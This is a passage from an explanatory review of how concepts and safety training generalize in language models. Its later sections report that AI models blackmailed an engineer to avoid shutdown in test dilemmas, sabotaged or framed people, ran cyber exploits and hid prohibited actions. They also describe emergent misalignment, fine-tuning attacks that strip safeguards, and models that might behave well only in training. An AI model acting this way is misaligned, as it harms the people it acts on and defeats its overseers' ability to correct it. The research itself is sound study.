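| Shuffled examples, with function vector | 90.8% | 96.5% |

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced the antonym of x 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it.

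A function vector might only make the model more likely to produce a certain kind of word, such as a plural. To check this, Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors that favoured the same 100 output words as the originals. The substitute for antonyms scored 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the real vector, so most of the real vector's effect came from something other than favouring those words. The substitute for capital cities came closer to the real vector, scoring 58.1% compared with 83.2%.

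Models also seem to depend on these heads in normal use. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* removed heads from 12 language models and found that the function-vector heads are responsible for most of the models' few-shot learning, especially in larger models.

### Finding concept vectors

Function vectors clearly affect behaviour, but that doesn't make them invariant. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this in four models, Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion weights) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion). They used seven concepts (antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural) in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. Each combination of concept and format had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050.

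They searched for invariant heads with representational similarity analysis, a technique from neuroscience. For each head, they measured how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts, using the cosine of the angle between them (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). They then calculated the rank correlation between these similarities and a second list, which has a 1 for each pair with the same concept and a 0 for every other pair. An invented example with four prompts and two heads shows what the score rewards:

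| Pair of prompts | Same concept | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, open / antonym, multiple choice | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Category, open / category, multiple choice | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Antonym, open / category, open | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Antonym, multiple choice / category, multiple choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Antonym, open / category, multiple choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Antonym, multiple choice / category, open | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

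Head 1 groups prompts by concept and scores 1, while Head 2 groups them by format and scores −0.5. Adding up the outputs of the highest-scoring heads gives a concept vector.

In the larger Llama model, function vectors behaved much like head 2. For the same concept, vectors from open and multiple-choice questions were nearly at right angles, while vectors from the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90. Function vectors still grouped by format when the multiple-choice answer was a word instead of a letter. Concept vectors grouped mainly by concept, though they kept some trace of format. The two methods also picked different heads, and their top five did not overlap in any of the four models.

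### Steering with the two kinds of vector

Opiełka and colleagues then gave the models prompts that mixed antonym pairs with English–French translations and ended with a new English word. After "salty", the larger Llama model assigned a probability of 49% to the beginning of the French "salé" and 2% to "sweet". They added antonym vectors from each of the three formats and recorded which continuations gained the most probability.

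| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open questions in French | Beginnings of two French antonyms, +31 and +27 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice in English | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vectors encoded the format as well as the concept. For example, the one from multiple-choice prompts pushed the model to start an answer like "(a)". Across the other concepts and models, function vectors usually had a larger effect than concept vectors when the formats matched, but they often lost that advantage when the formats differed, most of all with multiple choice. Concept vectors had smaller but steadier effects. In a Spanish version of the task, a concept vector from English antonyms steered the model towards Spanish antonyms,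 so it wasn't tied to English words.

The multiple-choice result is less secure than the result across languages. A 2025 study by Opiełka and colleagues used the two Llama models with a slightly different prompt and found that vectors of both kinds had almost no effect when they came from multiple-choice questions. Concept vectors in that study worked best when scaled to ten times their normal size. Scaling them that much shows what the vectors can do, but not how much the model normally relies on them.

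### No shared vector for "next"

The 2025 study also looked for the concepts "previous" and "next". In some prompts, the model had to continue a familiar list, from Monday to Tuesday or from seven to eight. In others, it had to find the letter or word just before or after an asterisk in a jumbled row, skipping any dots. The larger Llama model correctly answered 98% of the list items and 62% of the asterisk items. Yet no head represented "next" or "previous" the same way across these tasks. The best head scored 0.16 on the similarity analysis, compared with 0.75 for the best head for verbal concepts such as antonyms.

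Opiełka and colleagues connect this to failures on letter-string analogies, in which a model must apply "next" to an altered alphabet. The larger model, tested on 20 problems per alphabet, scored 35% on the normal alphabet, 10% with two letters moved, and 0% with ten or more moved.

The comparison between verbal and positional concepts is somewhat uneven. Finding an antonym is much the same task in French as in English, whereas continuing the weekdays relies on memory and the asterisk task requires searching the prompt. These procedures might share little even in a system that had the concept "next". The analysis also detects only concepts that lie along consistent directions, and the researchers acknowledge that the models might encode "next" in a more complicated way. The result is still a good example of high accuracy without a detectable shared concept.

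### ConceptARC-100

Researchers can use grid puzzles to study one concept across many different rules. Mondorf and colleagues wrote a program that builds puzzles from a layout (the objects in the grid), a selector (which of them to change) and an action (how to change them). One task might recolour the objects inside a rectangle. Changing the selector to pick objects above a reference object changes the task's concept from "inside and outside" to "above and below".

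They used the program to create ConceptARC-100, which has 100 new tasks for each of the 16 concepts in the original ConceptARC, or 1,600 in total. They reviewed every task by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. An independent annotator picked the intended concept from the list for 96.75% of the tasks. Each task has three solved examples and ten test grids, compared with three in the original.

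The best of eight open-weight language models, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the tasks but all ten in only 23.2%. It would have solved all ten in about 63% of the tasks if it had solved either all or none of the grids in each task, and in about 1% if its errors had fallen at random across all the grids. The actual figure suggests that the model often inferred only part of a rule, or inferred the rule but applied it unreliably. Even a solver that inferred every rule but drew 95% of grids correctly would fail at least one grid in 40% of the tasks.

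Qwen3.5-27B did best on "center" (83%) and "extend to boundary" (81%), and worst on "order" (40%), "same and different" (36%) and "count" (33%). It scored 86.7% on the original ConceptARC, although Mondorf and colleagues judge the new tasks no harder. The original puzzles have been public since 2023, so the model may have trained on them. The "count" tasks also use a new answer format, stripes drawn across the input grid, which may have contributed to the drop in accuracy from 91% to 33%.

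Mondorf and colleagues also trained VARC, the 18-million-weight network from the test-time training experiments, on the solved examples of all 1,600 tasks. With three examples per task, it solved 17.6% of the test grids, and all ten grids in 2% of the tasks. With 24 examples per task, it solved 77.4% of the grids, and all ten in 58.3% of the tasks. The language models all scored lower than this, but they had only three examples per task, so the scores aren't comparable. VARC's improvement shows that a network of the same size can learn these rules much more reliably from more examples.

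### Grouping tasks by operation

To see how the models represented the tasks, Mondorf and colleagues recorded the hidden state just after the third solved example and averaged it over eight sets of examples. They calculated how often a task lay closer to another task with the same label than to one with a different label. Chance is 50%. The table gives the results for the Qwen3.5-27B layer that grouped tasks most strongly by action, and for the vectors that VARC learned for each task.

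| Tasks grouped by | Qwen3.5-27B, layer 39 | VARC |
|---|---|---|
| Action, such as recolour, remove or move | 73.4% | 86.2% |
| Intended concept | 64.5% | 70.8% |
| Layout | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| Selector | 57.7% | 54.8% |

Layout mattered most in Qwen's early layers, and action mattered most in later ones. Three other language models showed the same shift. Visual similarity explains little of it. When the researchers compared only tasks with similar layouts and similar-looking grids, Qwen's score for action fell from 73.4% to 71.6%. A comparison based on visual features alone reached 60.0%.

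"Recolour" is also an abstract concept, and tasks that involved it clustered together even when their rules were quite different. The models had therefore abstracted across tasks, but mostly in terms of operations and less in terms of relations such as "inside". Still, among tasks that required extending the edges of objects, VARC separated those about objects inside a region from those about objects outside it. However, it also divided another cluster by whether the pattern was pink or grey, a surface detail.

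This method could easily miss a concept that occupies a small part of the hidden state. The concept vectors that steered best in the 2026 antonym experiments came from at most five heads per model, out of a thousand or more in the Llama models, so a measure based on the whole hidden state would probably have missed them. Mondorf and colleagues also didn't change the representations, so they don't know whether the models use this grouping to solve puzzles.

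### One concept in many languages

Different languages express the same concept in different words, so multilingual models are a natural place to look for invariance. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They report that when they asked for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness became active and led to one for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared a larger proportion of its circuitry across languages than a smaller model did.

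Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether such representations affect the output in *When Meanings Meet*. They recorded a model's activations while it translated the word for "mill" between several language pairs, such as Spanish to English and Polish to Russian, and averaged them. They then inserted the average while the model was translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. The model answered "moulin", the French word for "mill", as it should if its representation of "mill" is independent of language.

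They repeated this with 256 pairs of nouns at 26 points in the training of EuroLLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights. For most language pairs, from early in training, the model produced the inserted concept in the right language about as often as when it translated directly, or more often. The method worked less well for rare words and for output languages with less training data. Some of the apparent improvement was only a change of meaning. For instance, the French "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado, and averaging over languages favoured the lawyer.

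*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) found that grammar transfers between languages too. The researchers found a direction in the hidden state that switches a verb between singular and plural in one language, then moved the hidden state along that direction in another language. They studied 15 languages, four models and three constructions. The effect transferred much more strongly than in control tests, and more strongly between languages with similar grammar. Unlike in Anthropic's result, larger models didn't show significantly more transfer than smaller ones, though all four had under four billion weights.

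Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, looked for neurons that matter in each of six languages. Across 20 open models, newer generations had a larger share of such neurons. Removing them from recent models did far more damage than removing neurons specific to one language. The researchers see this as a sign of abstract thought, but a neuron may be essential in every language because it does something basic, such as keeping activations in a workable range.

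Function vectors look much more alike across languages than across question formats. In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), vectors from English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian prompts had similarities of 0.94 to 0.96 in one model and 0.85 to 0.93 in another. These figures are weak evidence on their own, because vectors that shared only a question type averaged 0.90 in the antonym experiments. The fact that a vector from one language still worked in another is better evidence. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues similarly found in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) that a vector for translating English into one language improved translation into others.

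However, this sharing is incomplete. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained on English alone with models trained on English and one other language. Adding the second language shifted English concepts such as "wedding dress" relative to other concepts by more than two English-only models differed from each other. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026), which also looks for concepts that don't lie along a single direction, found that sharing between very different languages depends heavily on the training data and was close to zero in GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English. A model thus seems to share concepts across the forms that its training data leads it to connect.

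### Representing a concept and using it

A model can have a concept in two senses. It represents the concept if some part of its activity stays similar across surface forms and differs from the activity for other concepts, and it uses the concept if changing that activity changes its answers accordingly. EuroLLM meets both conditions fairly well for nouns, at least when translating single words.

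In a test with antonyms, Opiełka and colleagues copied activations from one format into another to see which heads restored the right answer. They again found function-vector heads and none of the top five concept heads. In the 2025 study, adding a function vector to a prompt without examples made the larger Llama model perform the task 58% of the time, compared with 2% for a concept vector. A concept vector can apparently strengthen a concept that is already in the prompt but can't make the model perform the task without examples. The model's concept vectors could also be correct when its answers were wrong.

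Opiełka and colleagues offer two explanations. The concept heads may detect which relation is present and pass it to the function-vector heads, which carry out the task in the current format. Alternatively, the concept heads may be a backup that plays little part in normal use. If the first explanation is right, a model could fail in a new format because the link between detection and execution is weak, and training on the same concept in many formats might strengthen it. If the second is right, an invariant representation would do little for robustness unless something else in the model failed. Removing the concept heads and testing the model on unfamiliar formats would help decide between the two explanations.

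## Whether principles taught in safety training carry over to new situations

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes two ways a model can fail under distribution shift. In capability misgeneralization, the model acts incompetently. In goal misgeneralization, it competently advances an unintended goal. "Goal" here describes a pattern in behaviour, whether or not the model represents a goal internally.

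The difference matters because the usual remedies can make a model's behaviour worse. Suppose a model plans with two learned parts, one that predicts what its actions will do and one that estimates how good the results are. Better predictions reduce incompetent behaviour. But if the estimates are systematically wrong, better predictions also make the model better at producing the wrong result.

### The agent that ran past the coin

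A clean early example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only when it reaches a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents still got through the levels, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. During training, moving right and getting the coin had earned the same reward.

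To make the definition precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that a model takes. The probability p_agt(τ) averages over reward functions that the model might be pursuing, and p_dev(τ) averages over fixed rules for acting that pursue nothing. A model misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting while, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

In a small grid world, the test for goal-directedness gave a probability of 99.99% to a policy that walked to the goal's old location and 7% to one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation becomes intractable in larger environments, so for the games the researchers inferred the policy's goal from its behaviour.

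CoinRun generates new levels endlessly, but this variety didn't teach agents to seek the coin because its position stayed fixed. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Agents needed more variation in a maze game with cheese in the top right corner. They kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear over a fairly large area.

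Sometimes training data don't show which feature a model is meant to learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time, matching colour rather than shape, even though the reward had been correct throughout training.

### Training on cases like the test

Developers of language models can't include every situation in safety training, so they need its lessons to carry over to new ones. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas. In one, the model works as an agent with access to a company's email and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models, including Anthropic's Claude 4, blackmailed the engineer. Other dilemmas tempt the model to sabotage a rival's research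 or frame someone for a crime.

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. They think that when the model acted as an agent, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs, much of which comes from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a dilemma had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. Falling back on pretraining in this way resembles how a Bayesian learner relies on its prior when it has few relevant examples.

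The researchers first generated many dilemmas with the same structure as the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model resisted the temptation. The misconduct rate, averaged over the three kinds of dilemma, fell only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then improved the responses by giving the model extra instructions while generating the data, for instance to be open about its uncertainty and to leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training. The model again resisted the temptation in every example, but it more often discussed the ethics of the choice. Training on these responses reduced misconduct to about 3%.

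### Training on advice about someone else's dilemma

The most efficient dataset looked quite different from the test. In it, a user asks for advice about a difficult situation, so the model has no dilemma of its own and no action to take. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and the model gives a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. In one example, the security architect of a power grid wants to let automated defences cut off more of the network without human approval. The model discusses the trade-offs and leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid.

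| Training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, model resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, model resists and discusses the ethics | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger dataset | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

(A token is a word or part of a word.)

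Training on the advice data thus matched the results of training on the best test-like data, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which tests for many kinds of misconduct in other situations. Training on test-like dilemmas reduced misconduct on the test but not in this separate assessment. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky, because such training makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer.

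A comparison of released models supports the same conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas similar to the test, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them. The two models also differ in other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

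The quality of the answers mattered much more than the fact that they gave advice. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it using the relevant part of the constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Leaving out a similar revision of the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, within the margin of error.

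This is good evidence that a principle can carry over from conversation to action, but the test was closer to the training than it first appears. To generate the advice data, the researchers gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked for relevant principles. So although the test used a new format, the developers had chosen the subject of the training with this failure in mind. Lake and Baroni's network had a similar advantage because it practised on the kinds of novelty in its tests. The automated assessment is stronger evidence of broad transfer because it covers more kinds of misconduct.

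### Documents and stories about good conduct

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to teach the constitution through documents instead of conversations. Some of the documents they generated discussed the constitution in the form of ordinary pretraining text, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Others were fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The researchers trained a base model on these documents and then on a small general set of conversations, so that it could act as an assistant.

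A large collection that emphasized positive stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because the experiment covered only blackmail and started from a different model. Larger collections worked better, up to 350 million tokens, the largest size tested. Adding about 12,000 stories that portrayed good mental health, many of them about ordinary difficult conversations, reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories did not target blackmail or the other test dilemmas.

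Models that recalled a constitution's contents better also tended to commit less blackmail, which suggests that they had learned more than how to recite it. But their learning was incomplete, since models, even Claude Opus 4.5, gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think.

Later training can also erase what a model learned earlier. To test for this, Kutasov and colleagues trained three of four versions of a small model on constitution documents, then ran reinforcement learning on all four. The three continued to perform better than the fourth. In a separate experiment, they added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to conversations about harmful requests. The model never needed the tools, but its conduct in the agent dilemmas improved somewhat faster. As with the randomly placed coins, the additions varied a feature that had been nearly constant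 in safety training.

The study doesn't establish why these methods work. Teaching reasons is one possible explanation, but the better answers may also have differed from the weaker ones in other ways. Most of the experiments used small or medium-sized Claude models, and the researchers had no systematic evidence about larger ones. They don't expect these methods to prevent a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards.

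### A less favourable assessment

Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team was more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and had tried to cover up prohibited actions.

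This is consistent with the experiments. Kutasov and colleagues found that the most direct form of safety training transferred badly. But Anthropic had used their better methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, and serious misconduct still occurred. Lindsey's statement is a general judgement, so it doesn't measure how often these methods fail, but it is a reason not to treat the 1% figure as a rate for conduct in general.

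Some other work is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods against ten known problems, including deception and compliance with harmful requests. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimized for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, public benchmarks already measure these failures, and a fix for deception that works on another deception test shows less transfer than one that prevents a kind of misconduct nobody had thought to measure.

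### Bad conduct transfers too

Broad transfer can also be harmful. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws and didn't warn the user about them. When asked open-ended questions unrelated to code, the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned, compared with almost none of the original model's. The rate was lower on a wider set of questions.

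In one control, they trained another model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This model did not become broadly misaligned. Because the code was the same in both cases, the broad change must have depended on what the answers implied about the assistant's conduct towards the user. Kutasov and colleagues' results show the same pattern in the opposite direction, since models learned more from identical choices when the responses included good reasons.

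Later researchers explained the effect by the kinds of character a model has learned to imitate. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a direction in a model's activations associated with morally dubious characters. Moving the activations along this direction made misaligned answers more common, and moving them the other way made such answers rarer. On this account, the model learns many characters in pretraining, and flawed code without a warning is evidence for a bad one, so fine-tuning on such code strengthens that whole character. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

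*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the misalignment caused by narrow fine-tuning varies across questions but is partly predictable. A model's activations on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards, even when the activations came from the pretrained model, before any instruction training. Fine-tuning also changed activations in similar ways on the training prompts and on the unrelated test questions. The researchers varied the learning schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well with less broad harm, but found no strong example. This fits the idea that the broad change is an easy solution for training to find, though other methods might still avoid it.

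Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found that removing training examples that teach bad conduct often works surprisingly poorly as a way to prevent it. Developers commonly fine-tune a model on answers from another model, its teacher. Engels and Nanda, at Google DeepMind, traced two unwanted traits in a version of Gemini, blackmail in the fictional dilemma and confusion about dates, largely to its teacher. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with those of a different model removed the traits, but deleting the prompts did not. Perhaps the remaining answers still carried the traits, while the replacement answers taught an alternative. Engels and Nanda don't know which features of the data were responsible.

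### Meta-learning a safeguard

None of these safety methods is explicit meta-learning, but *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) applies meta-learning to a different threat. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune them to remove its safeguards. Tamirisa and colleagues simulated such attacks during training. Their method uses two loops like MAML's, but it searches for weights that resist harmful fine-tuning.

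The method starts from a model that already has a safeguard, such as an inability to answer questions about biological weapons. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker A fine-tunes the weights θ to restore the dangerous ability, which gives attacked weights A(θ). The outer loop checks whether the safeguard survived and changes the original weights to

minimize λ₁ × average over attacks of L_safe(A(θ)) + λ₂ L_keep(θ)

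L_safe is high if the attack succeeded. L_keep is high if the model has lost its ordinary abilities, and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two aims. Without the last term, the method could make the model safe by making it useless. Like first-order MAML, the method saves computation by not differentiating through every step of the attack.

The choice of L_safe mattered. If the outer loop simply rewards high error on dangerous questions, the model can learn merely to delay the attacker for the few dozen steps of the simulation, after which the error falls quickly. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues therefore rewarded uncertain predictions, which spread probability over many possible next words. In their tests, the resulting safeguards resisted much longer attacks than those used in training, though the model's general abilities declined somewhat. The safeguards were less durable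 in later tests than these results had suggested.

### Learners with objectives of their own

Meta-learning raises a further concern about goals. In MAML, the designers specify the loss that the inner loop minimizes, but in memory-based meta-learning, the outer loop shapes the whole inner process and nobody specifies its objective. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues argued that training could produce what they called a mesa-optimizer, a network that itself searches for actions that score well on some internal objective. That objective would have to give good results in training, but it could differ from the designers' objective elsewhere.

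The standard analogy is evolution, which selected for the number of descendants but produced people who care about food and love, things that used to go along with having descendants. Hubinger and colleagues also described a worse possibility. A mesa-optimizer with some understanding of its own training could behave well throughout training to keep its objective from being changed. More varied training examples would not reliably correct such a model, because it would behave well on all of them.

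Training on varied tasks makes shortcuts such as "move right" less useful, but it may have a drawback. Hubinger and colleagues expected varied environments to favour learned optimizers, since one general search procedure can replace many separate rules.

The main reply is that an agent can competently pursue a wrong goal without being a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two and note that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization. Their CoinRun agent didn't have one consistent objective. The part that estimated future reward gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there, while the part that chose actions simply moved the agent right. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the positions it had rated highest.

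Learning to learn does not by itself imply a separate goal. Ortega and colleagues' coin predictor acquired a learning procedure, but a simple table of counts can describe its behaviour. The concern about separate goals applies more to systems that plan over long periods, and the small meta-learning experiments provide little evidence about those. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger, posting as evhub, considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

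If a model might behave well only because it is in training, good behaviour in tests isn't enough to show that the principles it was taught will carry over to new situations. Researchers would also need evidence from its reasoning or its activations. The written reasoning may become less informative, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps. That makes it more important to find out whether a model's internal concepts, such as those researchers have traced across languages, also guide its behaviour.
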